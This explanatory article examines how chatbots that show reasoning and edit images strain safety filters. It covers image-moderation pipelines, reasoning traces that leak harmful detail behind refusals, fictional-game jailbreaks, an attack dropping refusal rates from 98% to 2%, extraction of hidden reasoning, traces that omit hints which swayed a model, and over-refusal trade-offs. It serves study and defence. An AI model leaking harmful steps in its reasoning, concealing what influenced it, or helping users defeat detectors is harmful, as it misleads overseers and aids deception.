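# Visible reasoning and image editing in chatbots, and how they weaken safety filters

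## How chatbots that reason and edit pictures are moderated

Moderating a chatbot means controlling which requests it fulfils and which of its answers reach the user. The first chatbots handled only text. OpenAI's ChatGPT and its main competitors can now also discuss photographs, edit them and create new images in a single conversation, and many write out some reasoning first. A chatbot's safety stack is the set of checks that can refuse a request or block a result. It is meant to block whatever the operator's rules forbid, such as sexual images of real people or a diagram that would help a novice make a toxin. Newsrooms, banks and social networks have a separate task, which is to work out which of the pictures they receive from many sources are genuine. Chatbots that can explain a picture and then edit it make both tasks harder.

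OpenAI's image models produced more than 3 billion pictures a week in September 2026, according to the company's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026). Eight weeks later, *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reported 4 billion a week across ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex and the API, which other firms use to build the models into their own products. An OpenAI executive said ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of November, 200 million more than two months before, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet IT之家. At 4 billion pictures a week, even if only one in a million broke a rule and slipped past every check, users would receive 4,000 such pictures a week.

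Google's competing image models are called Nano Banana. Google announced the second generation, also known as Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, early in 2026, according to Neowin's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 to rival Google's Nano Banana 2*. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, could already edit uploaded photographs in 2025. OpenAI publishes system cards for its image models. These documents describe safety tests and safeguards in enough detail to trace a request through the checks one by one.

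### One edit, from message to picture

Image refinement means editing an existing picture to look better or more natural while keeping its subject and scene. For example, a user might upload a photograph of a grandmother in a garden and ask ChatGPT to remove a rubbish bin from the background and make the evening light warmer.

The message goes first to the chat model, a language model that takes in both text and pictures. Before answering, the chat model may write a reasoning trace, intermediate text that companies show to the user in full, in summary or not at all. For this request, it might write that the bin is behind the left-hand chair and that the face should stay as it is. The chat model then sends the image model the photograph and a written instruction, which may be worded differently from the user's request. When OpenAI added its image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT in 2023, the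 language model GPT-4 already expanded vague requests into detailed ones, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023).

ChatGPT Images 2.0, which OpenAI released in April 2026, can edit a picture in two modes. In instant mode, the image model draws straight away. In thinking mode, it reasons first, may search the web, and can make several pictures from one prompt. If a user asks it to remove a bin from a picture of their grandmother in a garden, either mode can produce the same scene without the bin.

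OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes checks at three points along this path. First, a prompt filter compares the written request with OpenAI's policies before it reaches the image model, and the system refuses if the request violates them. OpenAI calls this an upstream refusal. The request about the bin and the evening light passes. The second check is input blocking. A safety reasoning monitor, a separate model that OpenAI trained to reason about content rules, examines all the text and pictures going into the image tool and stops the generation if any of them contains a violation. The birthday photograph passes. The third check is output blocking, in which the same monitor examines the new picture, and the user receives it only if it passes.

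Some safeguards work outside this path. The chat model can decline to call the image tool, and OpenAI has trained the model behind thinking mode to turn a forbidden request into a harmless picture where it can. OpenAI also has reasoning models and human reviewers check conversations afterwards for people seeking help with biological weapons, and it suspends some accounts that show a pattern of misuse.

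### What information each check receives

A prompt filter checks words, and the same words can lead to very different pictures. In 2023, OpenAI's testers found that innocuous terms could stand in for forbidden visual content. The DALL·E 3 system card calls this trick "visual synonyms" and treats it as a weakness of input classifiers in general. An early version of DALL·E 3 also occasionally produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, and it sometimes drew public figures whom the user had not named. A prompt filter could not have caught these failures because they arose when the model generated the picture.

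The input check covers the uploaded picture as well as the text, but not the edited result. It also has to catch harm that arises only when the two are combined. A portrait of a mayor breaks no rule, and neither does a request to put the person in a photograph behind bars, but together they may produce a fabricated, compromising picture of a real person. A monitor that assessed the two separately could pass both. In September 2026 OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* listed a combined analysis of input pictures and prompts, aimed at malicious edits, as part of the stack. The same card describes the first check as a set of policy checks by a large language model, whereas the April card referred to safety classifiers. OpenAI does not report the effect of either change separately, so it is hard to say how much each one helps.

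Only the output check examines the picture the image model drew. This is a large advantage over guessing from the request, so it is worth keeping an image filter (a check on an uploaded or generated picture) as the last step even when the earlier checks are good. But a picture contains little about its circumstances. A picture of a mayor at a bridge opening looks the same whether or not the bridge ever opened. A birthday photograph doesn't show whether the person asking for the edit is a grandchild of the woman in it or a stranger, or whether she would mind. For these questions, the moderation system relies on rules about whole classes of pictures, which will be too strict in some cases and too lax in others.

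All three checks apply to making a picture. They do not cover what a chatbot writes about a photograph, or its reasoning trace, unless some of that text goes into the instruction for the image tool. For text the checks do not cover, the operator has to rely on the chat model's training and on its own text moderation, if any.

### From separate classifiers to a single conversation

The division between text checks and image checks goes back to systems that turned text into pictures, such as DALL·E 3. OpenAI ran a text classifier on the user's messages, added blocklists of words, had ChatGPT rewrite prompts to remove the names of public figures, and ran an image classifier on the finished picture. The text classifier was its existing Moderation API, but OpenAI had to build a classifier to detect "racy" pictures, meaning those with nudity or sexual content. This classifier used an existing network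 named CLIP to convert a picture into numerical features, and a small model to turn those features into a safety score.

OpenAI at first trained its new image classifier on pictures labelled according to their prompts. If the text classifier marked a prompt as unsafe, the resulting picture was labelled unsafe too. This worked badly because prompts marked as unsafe could still produce safe pictures, and the image classifier learned from the wrong labels. The first version caught one (1.6%) of 64 difficult racy pictures, many of which had a small offensive area in an otherwise harmless scene.

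Better training settings raised the share caught to 10.9%. OpenAI then corrected the labels with a Microsoft service that scores the picture itself, which raised it to 37.5%. More cleaned data helped further. The engineers also made artificial training pictures by pasting a racy image over a fifth of an innocent one, and finally had the classifier examine three sections of each picture instead of only the centre. The finished version caught 78.1%. On another test set, wrongly flagged pictures fell from 22.3% to 10.4%, while the share of racy pictures caught barely changed. Sixty-four pictures are too few for a precise estimate, but a rise from one picture caught to fifty is not noise, and it supports the view that pictures need their own check.

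In March 2025 OpenAI built image generation into its chat model, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes a generator that could take pictures as inputs and transform them, using everything the model knew. A request could then consist of a photograph, a sentence about it and the preceding conversation. Images 2.5, released in September 2026, extended this by letting users sketch a layout, place comments directly on a picture, and ask for successive changes, each building on the last. An instruction may therefore be a drawing, or a short comment whose meaning depends on where the user put it. Whether a request such as "a bit more like the second one" is allowed depends on what the second one shows.

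A user can ask a chatbot whether a photograph has been doctored, get a written assessment with reasons, and request an edit in the next message. A few years ago, the assessment would have come from a forensic tool or an expert, and the editing would have been done in separate software. Now the model makes the edit with the assessment in its context. This is convenient for most users, since a chatbot that can say why a portrait looks too dark can also brighten it. But it also means that a moderation check on any single message covers less of what the user is doing.

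OpenAI has responded by giving more moderation work to models that consider text and pictures together and reason about policy. It still uses single-purpose classifiers, and in November OpenAI (2026) published the documentation for one that detects child sexual abuse material in images.

### Forbidden pictures and fake pictures

A content filter checks whether the rules forbid a picture. A deepfake detector is a classifier that looks for signs that a face in a picture was swapped or manipulated, and an AI-image detector looks for signs that a generative model made the whole picture. A picture can pass the content filter and fail a detector, or the reverse, although people often call all three tools "AI safety filters". For example, a chatbot's rules may forbid a real photograph of a massacre, while a birthday card with the guests' faces swapped as a joke is acceptable in most places.

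The garden photograph is a more awkward case. A content filter should pass it. A deepfake detector should too, because the grandmother's face is her own. An AI-image detector might well flag it because a generative model produced the new version. That would not obviously be a mistake, since the light in the new version differs from the light on the day, even though the birthday took place and the woman was there.

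Content filters and deepfake detectors also run in different places. The chatbot's operator runs the content filter before the user gets the picture. Detectors mostly run later, on a social network or in a bank's identity check, where the picture arrives without the conversation that led to it. OpenAI's system cards describe no deepfake detector among the checks on finished pictures, and one would have little use there, because OpenAI knows that its own model made them. A picture can therefore correctly pass every check in the safety stack and still deceive people elsewhere. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* raised the prospect that metadata will become the only way to verify whether a person designed an image or a prompt generated it. Provenance marks apply this idea by recording where a picture came from in signed metadata or an invisible watermark.

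### Measuring filters and detectors

Deepfake detectors and content filters both miss some pictures they should flag and wrongly flag others. For example, a website might run both tools on 1,000 pictures, of which 100 are deepfakes and 50 break the site's rules. Some of the deepfakes also break the rules.

| Tool | Pictures it should flag | Flagged correctly | Pictures it should pass | Flagged wrongly |
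|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake detector | 100 | 80 | 900 | 45 |
| Content filter | 50 | 45 | 950 | 19 |

The detection rate is the share of fake pictures that the detector labels fake, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of genuine pictures that it wrongly labels fake, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Recall is the same measure as the detection rate, applied to the filter. It is the share of rule-breaking items that the filter catches, here 45 out of 50, or 90%. Over-refusal means blocking a harmless request, which the filter does here in 19 out of 950 cases, or 2%.

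Even with a false-alarm rate of only 5%, 45 of the 125 pictures the detector flagged are genuine, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. If only ten of the 1,000 pictures were fakes, the same detector would catch eight and wrongly flag about fifty. This second case is more realistic because most uploads to most websites are not deepfakes.

Each of these tools usually computes a score and flags anything above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more unsafe content but also flags more safe content by mistake. Adding another check has much the same effect, so a high recall means little without the over-refusal rate. OpenAI tested its 2025 image generator on conversations that outside testers had written to get past the safeguards. Turning on the chat model's own refusals raised the score for avoiding unsafe output from 95.5% to 97.1% but lowered the score for avoiding over-refusal from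 94.1% to 85.6%.

Recall also depends on which pictures are counted. In the Images 2.0 card, OpenAI counts only pictures that the model had already drawn and that an automated grader judged to break the rules. A model that seldom draws such pictures can therefore have lower recall than another model and still let fewer of them through.

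## What a chatbot's visible reasoning gives away

OpenAI's image checks mostly don't cover the reasoning trace or the chatbot's comments on a photograph. A trace can contain harmful instructions even when the final answer refuses to give them, and a filter that checks only answers will miss them. Even if every sentence in its comments on a photograph is harmless, a chatbot that explains why the picture looks fake also tells the user what standard it applied.

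### Harmful traces behind harmless answers

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasoningShield*, link the first problem to how developers train reasoning models. Most of the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct and safe, so a model can learn to refuse without learning to keep harmful detail out of the reasoning before the refusal.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) calls this pattern a leak. In its example, the chatbot refuses the request in its answer, but its trace has already covered practical details of the harmful act. The paper also describes the reverse, an "escape", in which a user presented a harmful request as part of a fictional game. The trace looked fairly harmless, but the answer contained usable harmful recipes. An operator who moved the filter from the answer to the trace could therefore catch leaks but would miss escapes.

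The evidence for leaks goes back to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from January 2025 whose weights anyone can download. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge its reasoning traces and answers separately. According to Li and colleagues' summary of that work, the traces often contained more unsafe content than the answers. R1 is now an old model, and later studies are better at separating the trace's contribution from the answer's.

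Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, collected 5,000 reasoning traces and their answers by giving 1,993 English and Chinese prompts, 57% of them unsafe, to four small open models. These were Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, Google's Gemma-4-E4B, and two altered versions of them that seldom refuse. Three larger models voted on each trace and each answer, and classed 46% of the traces and 45% of the answers as unsafe.

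Traces look hardly worse than answers in those totals, but the totals don't show how often the two disagree, because a harmful trace before a refusal cancels out a harmless trace before a harmful answer. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, the ordinary Qwen3-8B worked through detailed ways to get around a drug test and then declined to help. The altered models also raise both percentages, since they tend to comply in both the trace and the answer, so neither percentage is a rate for the chatbots that companies offer.

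*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of how often only the trace is unsafe. The researchers used Qwen3 models of four sizes, in which a user can switch reasoning on or off without changing the weights. A judge model labelled the trace and the answer separately. The researchers then counted the unsafe answers and the responses in which either the trace or the answer was unsafe.

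With reasoning on, unsafe answers to harmful requests rose from 47.1% to 52.8% in the smallest model (0.6 billion parameters) and from 18.3% to 20.0% in the largest (8 billion). The rise in the largest model narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. When the count also included reasoning traces, the increases were larger, ranging from 5.2 to 13.4 percentage points across the models, and far too large to be chance.

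With reasoning off there is no trace to count, so the gap between the increase in unsafe answers and the increase in the combined count shows roughly how often the harm was in the trace alone. In the 8-billion-parameter model, unsafe answers rose by 1.7 points and the combined count by at least 5.2. A filter that checks only answers would therefore have had nothing to catch in roughly 3.5% or more of the model's responses to harmful requests.

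These are small models that people run without an operator's safeguards. Three large commercial models in the same study gave unsafe answers to between 2.5% and 5.5% of harmful requests, so the Qwen3 rates are not a reliable guide to ChatGPT or its rivals. The rates also depend on how missing answers are counted. VibeThinker-3B, a small model tuned for reasoning, gave no final answer to 36% of the requests in one test set. Counting those as safe would have cut its rate of unsafe answers from 18.3% to 11.7%, but a missing answer is not a refusal, and the response may still contain a long reasoning trace.

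Studies disagree on whether reasoning makes a model less safe overall. *SafeRBench* (2025) also compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning on, it found more risk in the smallest model and in one with 235 billion parameters, but less in mid-sized models, which refused more often and gave less usable detail. Latif and colleagues found increases in risk at all four model sizes they tested. The two studies scored responses differently, which may explain the disagreement, but neither justifies assuming that reasoning will make a model safer.

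A leak might be acceptable if the trace led to better decisions. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) tested this by cutting traces off at different points and having four models finish the response repeatedly. After only a fifth of the trace, the completions already tended to agree on whether to refuse. With no reasoning, 70% to 97% of prompts got the same outcome, depending on the model and the prompt set. The paper concludes that the trace largely justifies a decision the model has already made. If that is right, much of the text that could leak comes too late to affect the decision to refuse. Still, reasoning changed the outcome for the remaining 3% to 30% of prompts, so switching it off would have some downside.

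More detailed leaks are more serious. Li and colleagues distinguish traces that hint at a harmful method from traces that give enough detail to carry it out, and an operator might reasonably tolerate some of the hints. Finding the serious passages takes work because traces are long. *HarmThoughts* (2026) labels 1,018 traces sentence by sentence, and they average 56 sentences each. It includes only harmful or partly harmful traces, yet even these contain neutral sentences and sentences that steer away from harm. This mixture may be one reason existing filters classify traces less accurately than answers.

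All of these tests used text. A chatbot that edits pictures can leak in the same way if it shows its reasoning, but the rates could be quite different for image requests.

### What an explanation adds to a verdict

Suppose a user uploads a portrait and asks whether it is real. A chatbot that replies only "real" or "fake" gives at most one bit of information. If it also names one of five reasons whenever it says "fake", there are six possible replies instead of two, and a reply can carry at most log₂(6), or about 2.6 bits.

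A reply carries that much only if all six are equally likely. The average information in a reply is the entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability of reply i. If the chatbot says "real" half the time and uses the five reasons equally often, the entropy is 1 + ½ log₂(5), or about 2.2 bits. If it says "real" nine times out of ten, the verdict alone carries about 0.47 bits on average and the reasons add about 0.23 bits.

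The chatbot's reasons give a user extra information only when it calls a portrait fake. The named reason then adds log₂(5), or about 2.3 bits, to the verdict. Without it, the user might need three more yes-or-no answers to work out which of the five reasons applied.

Actual explanations tend to mention several flaws. If a chatbot can name any combination of five flaws, it has 31 ways to say "fake" and one way to say "real", so its 32 possible replies can convey up to 5 bits. Giving each flaw's location adds more bits. But bits measure only how many possibilities a reply rules out, so a false explanation can carry as many as a true one.

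In *Naïve Exposure of Generative AI Capabilities Undermines Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked several chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, to describe how an expert would judge whether a face is genuine. The chatbots named much the same few criteria each time, without seeing a picture. They could also apply the criteria to particular faces, and the researchers found no explanation that contradicted its verdict. Many explanations identified specific flaws and their positions, although the researchers had not asked for that level of detail.

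Some of this agreement comes from the test itself, because the researchers' questions repeated the chatbots' own criteria back to them. Kim, Hwang and colleagues take the agreement as a sign that the criteria shape the judgment rather than justify it afterwards, but a chatbot that picked its verdict first and then wrote reasons to match would have produced the same results. The researchers also did not compare these verdicts with the truth, so a chatbot could have been consistent and still wrong about every face.

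### Whether the explanations are right

Tariq, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Are Not Yet Ready for Deepfake Image Detection*, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok on 100 images whose origin the researchers knew. Thirty were face swaps or re-enactments, in which software makes a person's face follow someone else's expressions. ChatGPT recognised 23 of the 30, Claude nine, Gemini three and Grok none.

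ChatGPT and Claude wrote the most coherent and detailed explanations, even though Claude had a poor record on these fakes. Gemini tended to sound too confident even when it was wrong. Grok accepted one visibly distorted face as real because the surroundings looked convincing. With only thirty pictures of this type, small differences between chatbots mean little, but the difference between 23 and none is large.

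In *Pixels Don't Lie (But Your Detector Might)*, Kuckreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used a larger set of 1,000 genuine photographs and 1,000 fakes. Half the fakes were new pictures and half were edits of real photographs, some made with Google's Nano Banana. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 96.6% of the genuine photographs correctly but only 34.5% of the fakes. Its overall accuracy was 65.5%, compared with the 50% it would have scored by calling every picture real.

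Chatbots have improved quickly since then, at least at detecting AI-generated portraits. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 198 portraits, under nearly the same conditions as 1,667 adults in an earlier study. A third of the portraits were genuine photographs, and the rest were versions of them made by ChatGPT and Google's Imagen 3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an accuracy of 92.8%, with genuine and AI-made pictures weighted equally. People in their twenties, the most accurate age group, averaged 88.5%.

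The results below come from all three tests. Each test used different pictures, so the results cannot be used to rank models across tests.

| Model | Fakes in the test | Detection rate | Genuine pictures judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | Face swaps and re-enactments | 0% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Face swaps and re-enactments | 10% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Face swaps and re-enactments | 30% | 77% |
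| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | Face swaps and re-enactments | 77% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | New and edited pictures | 34.5% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | New and edited pictures | 55.4% | 93.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | AI-made portraits | 87.1% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | AI-made portraits | 100% | 77.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | AI-made portraits | 96.2% | 31.8% |

Claude Fable 5 flagged every AI-made portrait, but it also flagged 22.7% of the genuine photographs. If a website used it to check 1,000 portraits, ten of them fake, it would flag all ten along with about 225 genuine ones. GPT-5.6 Sol would flag about nine of the fakes and about fifteen genuine portraits. The test required the models to give a reason with every verdict, so Fable 5 would also give a reason for labeling each of those 225 or so genuine portraits as fake.

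The 92.8% figure is not an accuracy rate for deepfakes in general, because the AI-made portraits date from July 2025 and the test contained no face swaps. The verdicts were also unstable. When Kim, Kim and colleagues changed the four labelled examples that each model saw before the test, and repeated this five times, about a quarter of the verdicts changed at least once, partly because the models' answers vary from run to run anyway.

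The same study provides the best evidence on whether the models' reasons are sound. It classified 3,738 one-sentence explanations and compared them with whether each portrait was AI-made or genuine. If a flaw is good evidence, models that cite it should be right more often on both kinds of portrait. Models that cited the most frequently mentioned flaw were right 24.4 percentage points more often than average on AI-made portraits, but 77.6 points less often on genuine photographs. This is what one would expect if models mention the flaw whenever they have decided on "AI", even when it isn't there. Explanations that called a portrait "natural" showed the opposite pattern, with models right more often on genuine photographs and much less often on AI-made ones.

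Still, when models called a portrait AI, they were right 12.2 points more often if they cited that common flaw than if they didn't. Citing the flaw therefore adds some information to the verdict, but much less than the confident wording suggests. Almost half of the adults in the earlier study said they had relied partly on intuition, whereas the models' explanations almost never mentioned guessing.

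*Look Before You Judge* (2026) suggests that such explanations come from what a model has learned about fakes in general, which lets it name a plausible flaw without finding it in the picture. The paper's method compares which parts of the picture the model attends to in the original and in a blurred copy, and uses the difference to select regions for closer inspection before the verdict. This improved accuracy by up to 12.8% across five open models and cut the rate of invented details by up to 21.3%. Since closer inspection helped, the unaided models were probably relying too much on what fakes usually look like.

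Detectors that write explanations have a similar problem. Kuckreja and colleagues trained a model to score explanations from 1 to 5 against the picture, using flaws that people had marked by hand. The best system, Qwen3-VL-235B, averaged 3.59. SIDA, which was built to detect fakes and explain its findings, averaged 2.32. *Omni-Fake* (2026) separates detection from explanation more directly. Its detector learned partly from rewards for good explanations, and removing those rewards made the explanations clearly worse but hardly changed detection. A detector can evidently learn to recognise fakes without learning to explain why, so a better explanation doesn't prove better detection.

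Many deepfake detectors produce no written explanation. Some are small classifiers that score CLIP's numerical features, as OpenAI's early image filter did, and those features may not correspond to anything a person could point to. A chatbot asked about the same portrait does not run that classifier or have access to its score, so its explanation may have little to do with what a bank's detector measures, even if it sounds like an expert's report.

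This limits what a chatbot can give away about detectors it has never seen. Its general criteria are hardly secret, since Kim, Kim and colleagues found considerable overlap with what ordinary people said they looked for. The user gains a diagnosis of a particular picture from a service that can also edit it. The diagnosis can help someone deceive a detector even if it doesn't match what the detector measures, because an edit can change those measurements along with the flaw the chatbot named. Kim, Hwang and colleagues found that such edits defeat several detectors.

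## Hiding, summarising or screening the reasoning

A chatbot's operator can keep harmful reasoning away from users by withholding the trace, showing a summary, or having a classifier check the trace first, and can combine these defences. OpenAI has never shown users the raw traces of its commercial reasoning models, while Anthropic and Google showed theirs for a time and then stopped.

### What companies show

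OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and showed users a summary of the reasoning instead of the full trace. Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models* quotes the company's reasons: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the traces for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI thought monitoring would work only if it did not train the model to keep its reasoning within the content rules. Without that training, the traces might contain text that OpenAI would not allow in an answer, so the company hid them from users.

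Anthropic at first did the opposite, releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 with its raw reasoning visible. Anthropic wrote in *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) that this would help users check answers, and that researchers had already used contradictions between a model's reasoning and its answers to look for deception. The company called the display a research preview and said it would reconsider the policy for later models. By June it had switched to summaries for its Claude 4 models. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* presented the summaries as a way of "preventing misuse".

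In 2025, Google also replaced raw reasoning with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. It had already removed the raw text from its API. Developers protested in *Massive Regression* (2025), a thread on Google's forum, where Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product manager, agreed that some uses need the raw text.

By late 2026 all three companies offered summaries, mostly on request. According to OpenAI's guide to its current models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, developers can request a summary but not the raw reasoning, and some must verify their organisation before requesting one. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, no setting returns Claude's raw reasoning, and the newer models return a summary only if a developer asks for one. Google Cloud's *Thinking* describes summaries that appear by default in its Agent Studio but only on request through the API. Users of the Claude app can open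 a "Thinking" section above the answer, according to Anthropic's help pages.

Anyone who runs DeepSeek-R1 or another open-weight model can read its traces, but a website that offers such a model can still hide them from visitors. *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (OpenAI, 2025) recommends this for OpenAI's own open-weight models, because the traces may contain harmful content or reveal the website's private instructions to the model. Anyone who downloads the models can ignore the recommendation.

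### Withholding the trace

When the reasoning is hidden, users still see the answer and how long it took. Developers also see how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model used for reasoning, since they pay for them. OpenAI says the number can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. An unusually high count might suggest that a request was difficult for the model, but it doesn't reveal a method or a list of ingredients.

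Withholding the trace makes the answer start sooner, because the server doesn't have to send the reasoning first. It doesn't make the answer cheaper, since the model reasons just as much. The wait can feel longer to the user with nothing on the screen, and OpenAI suggests having the model write a short opening message before it reasons at length.

Hiding the reasoning is a bigger problem for people who need to find out why an answer is wrong. If a chatbot misreads the date on a receipt, the answer shows only a wrong total, but a trace may show the mistake at once. VentureBeat's *Google's Gemini transparency cut leaves enterprise developers debugging blind* quotes developers who had used traces to improve their instructions to the model and now had to guess.

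Hidden reasoning can also leak. OpenAI and Anthropic send some developers' software an encrypted copy of the reasoning that only the company can decrypt. The software returns this copy with the next message so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Even so, Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* acknowledges that users could get Claude to reveal its hidden reasoning, and *What Is Reasoning* (2026) mentions a recent paper that extracted reasoning traces from closed models.

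Anthropic responded by tying the encrypted reasoning to the conversation that produced it. From 31 August 2026, the restriction applied to new API accounts on several models, and it applies to every API account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On some models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked one, can now use it. Anthropic says these limits make large-scale extraction harder, but doesn't claim that they prevent it. The limits also force some honest developers to rewrite software that edits earlier parts of a conversation.

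Hiding the reasoning from users does not improve the model's decisions. Li and colleagues cite an attack on the reasoning process that cut the refusal rate of OpenAI's o1 and o3 from 98% to 2%, even though OpenAI did not show users those models' raw reasoning.

### Showing a summary

Anthropic uses a second model to summarise Claude's reasoning as it arrives, which it says adds very little delay and preserves the key ideas. The model that does the reasoning never receives the summary, so a poor summary can't make the answer worse. Kilpatrick made the same point about Gemini when he called the change "purely cosmetic".

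Summaries can be surprisingly detailed. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a user asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long and the summary more than seventy. The summary includes the answer and an idea that the model considered but mostly dropped, which was to add something about the city's charm. If a request is harmful, a dropped idea could be the very thing that should not reach the user.

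A summary will usually omit some of the detail that makes a harmful method usable, but it may not if the method is short. Anthropic therefore also removes parts of Claude's reasoning for safety, and the developer's software receives those parts only in encrypted form.

Summarising is an even weaker safeguard when the reasoning concerns a fake portrait. If the trace mentions one flaw after several pages of hesitation, a good summary will include that flaw, so the user learns as much about the portrait from the summary as from the full trace.

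Developers, by contrast, complained that the summaries left out too much. In another reply in *Massive Regression*, Google conceded that its summaries lacked the depth developers needed to debug their prompts and check Gemini's assumptions. This seems hard to fix completely, because a summary that included every mistaken step would be almost as long as the trace and would leak almost as much.

### Screening the trace with a classifier

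Screening lets users read most traces in full. Anthropic used it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025. When the reasoning contained potentially harmful material about child safety, cyberattacks or dangerous weapons, the system encrypted that part and displayed a notice that the rest was unavailable. Anthropic expected this to happen rarely. Users could infer from the notice that the model had probably reached something sensitive, but not what it was.

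An operator can't simply reuse the filter it already has for answers. Li and colleagues collected 800 answers and 800 traces from four commercial models, had three safety experts label them, and ran existing moderation tools on both. They measured performance by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of a filter's flags that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

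The content filter in the first section's example flagged 64 pictures, 45 of them correctly, so its precision is 70%. Its recall is 90% and its F1 is 79%.

Meta's LlamaGuard-4 had an F1 score of 44.7% on Grok 3's answers and 29.3% on its reasoning traces. The score for OpenAI's Moderation API fell from 57.9% on answers to 52.3% on traces for Grok 3, and from 21.3% to 3.5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These tools were already poor at judging the answers, and a safe conclusion in a trace can also mislead them into missing a harmful passage in the middle.

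Li and colleagues built ReasoningShield for this task, a pair of small language models (1 billion and 3 billion parameters) that read the user's request and the trace but not the final answer. It first assigns the request to one of ten risk categories: violence, hate, deception, violations of rights, sex, child abuse, cybersecurity, prohibited items, economic harm or political risks. It then analyses the trace step by step, combines its findings, and scores the trace 0 (safe), 0.5 (potentially harmful) or 1 (harmful). An operator can choose a strict mode, which catches more harmful traces, or a permissive one, which raises fewer false alarms.

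The training data consisted of 7,000 requests and traces from four open-weight models. Three larger language models labelled each trace, and human experts settled the cases in which all three disagreed. The researchers used the data in two stages:

1. **Learning from clear cases.** They trained Meta's Llama 3.2 models on about 4,000 traces on which the three labelling models agreed. The small models learned to write the analysis as well as the verdict.
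2. **Learning from disputed cases.** On about 3,000 further traces, they gave the small model a correct analysis and verdict along with an incorrect pair, and trained it to prefer the correct one.

The second stage minimises the average of this loss:

L = −log σ(f(A⁺, J⁺) − f(A⁻, J⁻))

Here A is an analysis, J is a judgment, the plus and minus signs mark the correct and incorrect versions, and f is the score the model gives each pair. The function σ turns the difference between the scores into a number between 0 and 1. The loss is about 0.13 when the correct pair scores 2 points higher and about 2.13 when it scores 2 points lower, so training changes the model much more in the second case.

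For the final test, people labelled 2,200 traces from the same four open-weight models and from four commercial models that were not used in training. The table gives the F1 scores. "Own prompt" means that the general-purpose model received ReasoningShield's instructions instead of LlamaGuard's.

| Moderation tool | Open-weight models' traces | Commercial models' traces |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-4 | 56.2% | 33.7% |
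| OpenAI Moderation API | 60.7% | 44.8% |
| GPT-4o, LlamaGuard prompt | 76.0% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o, own prompt | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, own prompt | 89.0% | 82.5% |
| ReasoningShield-1B | 89.4% | 77.7% |
| ReasoningShield-3B | 91.8% | 81.4% |

Better instructions alone raised GPT-4o's score by 12 points on the open-weight models' traces and by almost 15 on the commercial ones. Much of ReasoningShield's lead over ordinary tools may therefore come from asking for a careful reading of each step, which a large model can do without special training. With the same instructions, Qwen2.5-72B did slightly better than ReasoningShield on the commercial models' traces. The small models' advantage is efficiency, as the 1-billion-parameter version is ten times faster than Qwen and needs 2.3 GB of graphics memory instead of 135 GB.

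Li and colleagues also checked whether ReasoningShield-3B correctly identified the harmful passages. Human reviewers confirmed the passages it cited in 89.2% of 120 risky traces and found nothing wrongly flagged in 80 safe ones. An operator could use this to remove only the harmful passage, though readers may easily guess the missing part from the surrounding text.

These scores would probably be lower in everyday use, because the test requests come mostly from safety benchmarks and F1 falls when harmful material is rare. If only five of the 1,000 pictures in the earlier example broke the rules, a filter with the same recall and over-refusal rate would have an F1 of about 31%.

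Screening also takes time. A classifier that judges the whole trace can't finish until the trace is complete, so the operator must either delay the display or show text that it may later have to withdraw. ReasoningShield reads only text, so if a trace discusses an uploaded photograph, the classifier can't look at the photograph to see whom or what the words describe.

### The dispute over showing reasoning

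Willison, who builds software with language models, was "not at all happy" with OpenAI's decision in 2024, and many developers felt the same way about Google's a year later. Their objection depends on the trace showing how the model reached its answer, and there is good evidence that it often doesn't. *Reasoning for No Reason* describes a test in which Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with hints that pointed to wrong answers. The hints swayed the models, but their reasoning often didn't mention the hints.

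Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told VentureBeat that most users can't make sense of raw traces. DeepSeek-R1 produced 30 pages of reasoning on a simple planning problem. In some experiments, models trained on false traces with correct results learned to solve problems just as well. Kambhampati thought summaries might be easier to understand, but doubted they would be any more faithful to what the model had done.

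This is a strong objection to treating a trace as proof that an answer is sound. It is a weaker objection to using traces for debugging, because a developer can test what the trace suggests. If the trace shows a misread date, the developer can make the date clearer and see whether the answer improves. The objection also doesn't make leaks less serious, because instructions for a dangerous act are just as usable if they had no influence on the model's answer.

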